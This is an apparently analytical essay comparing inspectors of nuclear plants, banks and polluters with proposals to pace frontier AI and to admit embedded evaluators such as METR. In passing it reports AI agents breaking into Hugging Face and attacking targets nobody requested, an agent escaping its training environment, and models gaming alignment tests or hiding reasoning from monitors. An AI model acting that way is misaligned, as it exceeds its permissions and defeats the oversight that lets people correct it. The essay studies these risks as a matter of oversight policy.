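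Shared liability adds to the pressure. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies help pay for a major accident at any American plant, which in Devanney's view makes them one another's insurers. Whalers and cigarette makers had no comparable reason to restrain a rival. If one fleet killed too many whales, the others lost some of their future catch, but none of them had to pay for the damage or faced the threat of being shut down.

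It is hard to know how much INPO contributed to the industry's later safety record. The NRC changed its own rules and practices after the accident, and Place told the American Nuclear Society that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. The other companies had strong reasons to want the problems at Peach Bottom fixed quickly, but their pressure had not achieved this by the time the NRC acted.

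Critics object to the secrecy. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes from 1986 findings in which INPO counted 431 shortfalls at Peach Bottom and warned that poor radiation controls might spread contamination beyond the site. INPO addressed the warning to the company, although people who lived nearby had an obvious interest in it.

Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, and an executive may accept a humiliating ranking in a closed room that he would dispute in public. But companies that fear a shared disaster also have a reason to keep bad news quiet, because a scandal at one plant can hurt them all. The arrangement is safe only if someone who sees the reports is willing and able to act on them. A White House commission followed this reasoning in 2010 when it considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling. Its co-chairman told Claims Journal that any such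 body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

Regulators do not always use their power to act. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 shutdown with a later case at Peach Bottom, in which security guards slept on duty and the NRC neither fined the owner nor ordered it to reduce power.

### Examiners stationed in large banks

Bank regulators go further than INPO by stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has cited bank supervision as a precedent for AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of these banks, failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. ProPublica reports that Beim could question anyone, on the understanding that the results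 would stay secret.

Beim had also advised the New York Fed in 1997, when he recommended that examiners monitor banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination. His 2009 report described some of the dangers of working so closely with banks. Several people told him that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference," which made the supervisors slower to find problems and less forceful in following up. Examiners permanently assigned to a bank sometimes made it hard for visiting specialists to get in. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

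Beim told ProPublica that some deference comes from the natural wish to get along with people one sees every day. The New York Fed tries to move examiners every few years for this reason. But much of what he found had little to do with the banks, so moving examiners between them would not fix it. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers sought consensus through many layers of review, each of which weakened the findings. Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire people who might be disruptive and to grade employees on their willingness to contradict their managers.

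His evidence came from interviews with dozens of employees after a disaster, when people tend to look for someone to blame. But the employees were criticizing their own institution and expected the report to stay confidential, so they had little to gain from exaggerating. The report became public in 2011, when a government commission on the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

### The Segarra dispute

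The New York Fed did hire more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks follow the rules. She joined in October 2011 and worked inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica later obtained the recordings.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. The Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold shares in its Brazilian business for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed to meet European requirements. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady," though the New York Fed's chief lawyer had warned him not to claim powers the New York Fed did not have. After the team questioned Goldman about the deal, one examiner worried that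 pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future, even though the law already required it to provide any information the New York Fed asked for.

Segarra's main task was to examine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. After nearly seven months, she concluded that it had no policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Silva pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. In a tense 40-minute meeting, he pressed her to change her conclusion. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. A week later he fired her, saying that she put her own judgment above everyone else's.

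The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns about any bank, and that its staff have several ways to express disagreement. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. Segarra sued, but a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding whether the firing was retaliation. In a letter to the court, the New York Fed (2014) argued, among other things, that the law did not cover violations by Goldman's parent company because the parent was not a deposit-taking bank.

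The recordings don't establish why she lost her job. They show her interrupting people, including her bosses, and some colleagues found her abrasive. But two outside experts who read Goldman's code for ProPublica agreed that it fell short of the guidance. Her manager praised her analysis while telling her to sound less "conclusory" and to seek consensus before using the word "definitely." Beim had warned against this pressure to agree. Even if the New York Fed had fair reasons to dismiss her, the recordings are good evidence that the pressure continued after his report.

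The Santander deal is weaker evidence of deference, because the examiners may have lacked the legal power to go further rather than been afraid to upset the bank. The recordings show signs of both problems.

After the recordings came out, Goldman restricted its employees' trading in individual stocks and bonds, according to ProPublica. Central Banking's *Dudley endures grilling on Goldman tapes* reported that senators questioned Dudley in November 2014 over fears that banks had "captured" the New York Fed, and that he defended its conduct.

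### State and federal examiners in turn

Regulators' leniency can be measured across thousands of examinations of smaller American banks. A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, and both use the same rating system. Banks can choose a charter partly for the regulator that comes with it, so comparing banks under different regulators would be misleading. After a 1994 law, however, state and federal examiners began taking turns at the same banks, every 12 months or every 18 months for smaller ones, and a bank's health could not determine whose turn it was.

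*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings each bank received between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners were tougher, making 62% of the downgrades and only 45% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating was 0.07 points worse after a first federal examination, and the next state examination reversed about 0.05 of that. The gap was largest in the rating for management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

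Banks also behaved differently during federal turns, reporting more bad loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and banks where the gap was wider were more likely to fail later. The rotation makes it unlikely that federal examiners were merely fussy, though it does not prove that leniency caused the failures.

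Agarwal and colleagues also examined why state regulators were more lenient. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Local unemployment explained the most. State regulators were most lenient, compared with federal ones, when local conditions were bad, which suggests that they were protecting the local economy. Some state departments also lacked money and skilled staff. The study covers mostly small banks that were rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so it cannot show what happens inside a bank like Goldman.

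A bank that dislikes its examiners can sometimes switch to a different regulator. In 2007, after its regulators became more critical, the large mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Kwak described as courting customers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had even more control over their inspectors. In 1996, a court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

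Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half the plants at random for the new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The experiment lasted two years and changed four things:

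- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

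Late in the second year, the researchers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of the plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the researchers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

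The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though a suspicious number of particle readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants at least once.

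Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues have reasons to think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditors, and random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus also helped.

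Pollution is also easier to check than many dangers, because a second engineer can take the same reading at the same chimney a few days later. No one can repeat an examiner's judgment of a bank's managers as exactly, although the rotation of state and federal examiners comes close.

### When closeness helps

Knowing the work well does not seem to dull an inspector's judgment. INPO's teams included people who ran reactors themselves, and they described Peach Bottom's failings accurately. They did not depend on Philadelphia Electric for their pay or careers, and their own companies would have suffered from an accident there. The Gujarat auditors were competent too, but under the old system they lost business if they told the truth.

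Being on site every day helps inspectors most in catching behavior that people hide from visitors. The operators at Peach Bottom could behave well while an INPO team visited, but they couldn't keep it up in front of engineers who worked every shift. Daily contact also makes it unpleasant to deliver bad news, so an examiner who stays on site needs a way to report findings before colleagues soften them. The General Electric engineers could take their findings to the NRC, while Segarra had to go through Silva first.

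Inspectors also need someone to check their work. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly when they knew that an engineer might repeat their readings and, later, that their pay depended on the result. Federal examiners checked the work of state bank examiners each time they took their turn inspecting a bank, but the state examiners kept reversing part of the federal downgrades. Checking an inspector's work may change little if the inspector loses nothing by being wrong.

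The state examiners' sympathy for their local economies may be the hardest influence to remove, because it is not corrupt. An inspector who cares about the people a shutdown would hurt has good reasons to wait, and those reasons are strongest when the shutdown would do the most harm. Someone further away may therefore need to make the decision to stop, as happened at Peach Bottom.

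## AI companies and employees who ask for a way to slow AI

A federal regulator could order the reactor at Peach Bottom to shut down. In 2026, several AI companies and more than a thousand AI company employees asked for a comparable way to slow AI development that would also apply to their competitors. Some wrote about a *pause*, a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. Others wanted *pacing*, which means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without stopping development.

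### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

The Anthropic Institute published the first of these appeals, *When AI builds itself*, on June 4. Outlook Business reports that Marina Favaro, who heads the institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote it. Tom's Hardware calls the institute Anthropic's research arm, so both writers depend on an AI developer for their pay.

They warned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its systems, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that people still choose which problems to work on.

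They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, a milder request than a call to stop. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause under two conditions. First, developers must have systems to verify that others around the world have really slowed or stopped, and that nobody is secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Second, the other developers at or near the frontier must also slow or stop in a way that outsiders can verify.

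Neither condition was met in June, so Anthropic had not committed to changing its own development. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise." Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but they did not propose any of these. They did promise research on the systems a pause would need.

They were cautious because a pause would be hard to verify. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the computers have many other uses. Whoever kept going while others paused could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the equipment and the trust, and Favaro and Clark thought there would not be that much time for AI. They also wrote that Anthropic could stop alone at once, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

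This is a serious argument, and whaling fleets and cigarette makers faced the same problem. But it makes the offer hard to interpret, because a company could have made the same offer whether it sincerely wanted to pause or expected the conditions never to be met. The biologists of 1974 were easier to believe because they held off on their own experiments before they knew whether others would.

### The employees' statement

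In a public statement on July 28 called "Pacing the Frontier," more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked only that Washington support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these tools would be for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. The employees did not ask anyone to pause now.

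Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including senior executives such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, so it was not a revolt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signatories therefore took little risk with their employers. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared consequences or disliked publicity.

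The statement is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe. The signers had chosen careers in building AI, and by Calvert's reasoning a worry from enthusiasts deserves more attention than the same worry from lifelong opponents. But the list shows only how many people agreed with a mild request, not how many colleagues read it and declined to sign, or how many would support an actual slowdown.

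Axios also reported that the signatories thought no company could risk slowing down alone. Its headline compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. If AI companies are in that position, persuading each one separately that AI is dangerous will not make any of them slow down. Someone has to change the rewards, which is why the employees addressed a government.

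### Amodei's three steps

By September, leaders of the two companies were saying it was almost time to slow down. Pachocki wrote in an essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the essay less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which brought large gains in science and coding. OpenAI was still moving quickly, although it had paused parts of its development after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

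Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Little harm resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

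He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because researchers could learn little about the danger from such weak models. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how those failures arise. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

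This answers a common objection to delay, which is that nobody would use the time well. It also makes the case for waiting depend on continued access to capable models, which companies have and most outside researchers do not. Amodei did not want training to stop. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

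1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

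The first step, admitting evaluators, is the only one that binds Anthropic alone. Amodei committed the company to it at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Admitting evaluators does not itself slow AI. The second and third steps would, but Anthropic cannot carry out either by itself. Since June, the company had moved from describing conditions to accepting one obligation, which was to let evaluators observe it.

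Altman's reply was friendly. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. But he also worried that a few organizations might end up controlling AI. Pacing AI can conflict with preventing that, because limits are easier to negotiate and enforce when only a few companies can build the most capable models. OpenAI also called that month for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop," and Altman took the idea of common standards to the UN Security Council.

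### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. In November Pachocki proposed *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next piece of a huge amount of text. If it always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*.

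Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to estimate how fast progress had been. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same material from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

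The finding gives some support to the companies' claim that progress has sped up, although the scores are OpenAI's own. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing them. Pachocki admits that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built a broader proposal on this measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would prefer no superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of the future,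 but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Until someone settles the other questions, each company can interpret the proposal to suit its own plans.

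Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also manipulate it easily, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

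The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar view from outside the companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could manipulate its model's perplexity. The company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

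Larsen and colleagues worry more about two other problems. Further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. If companies keep discovering better training methods that they are not allowed to use, those methods will accumulate, and a company that broke the agreement or a thief who stole the methods could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods too.

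They still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a flawed limit would gain time and give companies something to improve. That seems right if companies treat it as a first version, but it would be worse than no limit if governments took a cap on pretraining as proof that they no longer needed to worry about other parts of AI development. Kaplan's objections are also consistent with Anthropic's interests, since any company would prefer a measure that leaves it room to advance, but the AI Futures Project, which has no model to sell, raised most of the same problems.

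### Suspicions about the companies' motives

Critics have offered several explanations for these appeals that have little to do with safety. The first is financial. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion days before its June appeal. Investors can also read a warning that AI may soon build itself as a sign that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. Tom's Hardware was suspicious of a company that talked about a pause while teaching its AI to build itself.

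The charge is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. If Anthropic was sincere, it would still have had reason to publish the warning in June, because its internal figures had been rising all year. A company interested only in its share price might also have left out the prospect of pausing, which threatens future revenue, and would have had no reason to point out that its most impressive figure was exaggerated. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June text, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The share offering matters more for what happens next, because a company with public shareholders will find it harder to explain giving up income voluntarily.

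A second suspicion is that the leading company wants a slowdown to protect its lead. Whether a slowdown would do that depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's score 80, and both gain 10 points a month. The rival will reach 100 in two months. A limit that halves both companies' rate of progress would make that four months, doubling the leader's head start. Under a ceiling of 100, the leader would have to wait while the rival caught up.

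Pacing in Amodei's sense could therefore favor the leader, while a ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman proposed would favor whoever is behind. Amodei wrote openly that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Supporters can reply that no company will accept a plan that makes it lose, so a workable plan has to protect the leaders' positions to some extent. But the leaders' support for a plan that protects them is weaker evidence of the danger.

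Critics also suspect the companies of seeking rules that suit themselves, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The companies have tried to influence the debate. OpenAI helped to word the employees' statement, and Altman discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials. In the same month, according to Willison, Anthropic stayed out of a joint statement defending AI models that anyone can download, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation," in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning downloadable models. A crackdown on distillation would still protect it from cheaper competitors, whether or not it improved safety.

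By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is not yet capture, because most of the companies' proposals have not become rules. The concern is a good reason to look at the details of any rule that follows. The suspicion would be much stronger if the law made outside evaluation so expensive that only the largest companies could afford it.

The last charge is collusion. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, led by Elon Musk, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to slow down by supporting the idea in public (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Whaling companies limited their catches in the 1930s mainly to keep up the price of whale oil, but an agreement to protect whales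 might have looked much the same from the outside.

The companies' best reply is that they made their statements openly and asked governments to take part, which cartels rarely do. Saying that everyone should slow down is also different from agreeing to do it. However, the second of Amodei's steps would be an agreement between competitors, and he had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about the question in *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

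Pachocki's plan may carry less legal risk, because Kaplan describes it as something each company could adopt on its own. But a company that adopts a limit alone cannot be sure its competitors will do the same, which is the problem that agreements solve. The lawsuit could therefore discourage the coordination the companies say they need, even if the subscribers eventually lose.

### What each call would cost

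One way to test all these suspicions is to look at how much the companies and employees asking for a way to slow AI have given up, and how much they would lose if others acted on their request.

| Call | Cost so far | Cost if acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, June | Research and meetings about verification | No new frontier models for a time, or slower ones, with competitors under the same restriction |
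| Employees, July | Little for most, since their employers endorsed the statement | Probably slower growth in the value of their shares |
| Amodei, September | A commitment to let in evaluators who may report failures | Later releases, and less control over the schedule |
| Altman and Brockman, November | OpenAI's perplexity scores, which its competitors can now study | No models beyond a limit until OpenAI can show adequate safeguards |

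The employees could lose a lot of money in a slowdown. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become extremely rich, and a slowdown that hurt the companies' valuations would make them less so. But the employees asked only for tools, which might take years to build, and many employees could have sold their shares by then.

OpenAI provides the best example of an AI company that has already made a sacrifice by pausing its work. In September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost." A company that has just failed to contain an agent has more than one reason to stop, including its reputation, so the pause is better evidence that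 OpenAI can interrupt its work than that it would do so over a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

None of the four calls required those who made it to accept a serious, lasting loss while their competitors carried on. The companies can fairly answer that such a loss would achieve little. Still, the evidence mostly fits Letterie and Swank's model. A call to slow down deserves attention when it comes from AI enthusiasts, but the slowdown they have asked for would leave their relative positions mostly intact.

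### Whether worried employees should leave

Individual employees can give up their own part in the work, which their companies have not done. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger rose sharply afterward. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made the general case for leaving in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

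Resigning is stronger evidence of concern than signing a statement, because it usually means giving up a salary, interesting work, and perhaps unvested shares. It also frees people to criticize their former employer without worrying about a manager's reaction. Employees who stay may change their views more than they notice. A safety researcher who eats lunch every day with the people training the next model is under at least as much pressure to see things their way as the bank regulators Kwak described. Staying can also give a company unearned credibility, since it can point to its worried employees as proof that it takes the danger seriously.

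Leaving also ends a person's access to the work, as it would have for Oppenheimer's committee in 1950. A researcher who leaves an AI company can describe what they saw there, but their knowledge soon goes out of date because models improve so quickly. Their replacement may also worry less. If only the most concerned employees follow Bengio's advice, fewer people who want to slow down will take part in the companies' later decisions.

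Insiders have also produced evidence that no outsider could have. METR could measure the recent acceleration at OpenAI only because Pachocki, who had signed the July statement, decided to publish the company's scores. Employees who stay at AI companies can also speak frankly. *AISN #81* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. An outsider would have had much less basis for that judgment about current models.

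However, Pachocki and Hubinger are senior, and their companies had already endorsed the idea of a slowdown. A junior engineer who speeds up training has no scores to publish and little say in what the company does. The case for staying is weakest for such engineers, because their daily work adds to the problem and they can do little there to solve it. It is stronger for people who study the models' failures or decide what the company discloses.

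Companies need their employees less as AI takes over more of the work. If Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, losing one engineer slows the company less than it would have in 2023, and the same resignation may hardly matter in another year or two. Employees who plan to stay and object when things get bad may find that by then the company no longer needs their cooperation. They therefore have reason to decide early what would make them leave, and to tell colleagues, since a company can replace one person far more easily than several hundred. The signers of the July statement learned how many of them were worried, but they petitioned a government and did not threaten to stop work.

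## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In September, Anthropic agreed to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei wanted them to help assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and gave METR as an example. METR had already published several reviews of Anthropic's safety claims, so its record gives some idea of how independent an evaluator can be when it needs the company's permission for access.

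Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Companies also use their models internally long before selling them, and the danger during that period depends partly on how well the companies monitor the models and respond to warning signs. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But evaluators cannot inspect a company's internal monitoring by testing the product it sells.

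### METR's donors and free computing

Donors pay for most of METR's work. The funders it lists include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, a funding program housed at TED, many individuals, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, donors committed about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*.

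METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no payment for its assessments. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. Customers normally pay for tokens, which are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR calls the free supply "significant" and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

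Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a finding, but it doesn't make the evaluator less biased.

METR's funding avoids the worst feature of the old pollution audits in Gujarat, where each plant hired and paid its own auditor, but AI companies still decide whether to let METR in. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of AI models from March 2023 to September 2026, and produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and the Qwen series. A company cannot easily stop METR from testing a model already on sale, but it can deny METR access to unreleased models and internal records.

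### From pilot tests to reviews of a company's case

METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its early work measured what models could do on a computer. METR says it ran such evaluations partly to "pilot third-party evaluator arrangements." The evaluations did not certify that a developer was acting safely.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is still too early to talk about auditing AI companies. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies make no standardized claims about risk that others could verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A company may report good results on an alignment test when training has merely taught the model to game the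 test.

In October 2025 METR took on the broader task of judging a company's whole argument that its models were safe. Anthropic had written a report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

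According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read Anthropic's full report, a draft critique by an internal team, and samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason in a misaligned way "instinctually," without writing its thoughts where monitors could read them. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it would create a significant risk in a model with such limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, so the final version listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones. These fixes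 are a benefit of review, but they mean readers see a stronger case than the one the evaluators first received.

METR also assessed what Anthropic had withheld from the public and found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. But it acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its process would not work against a developer trying to game it.

Two more reviews followed in the first half of 2026. In March, METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of answering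 such questions accurately.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and report their conclusions. SecureBio and Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

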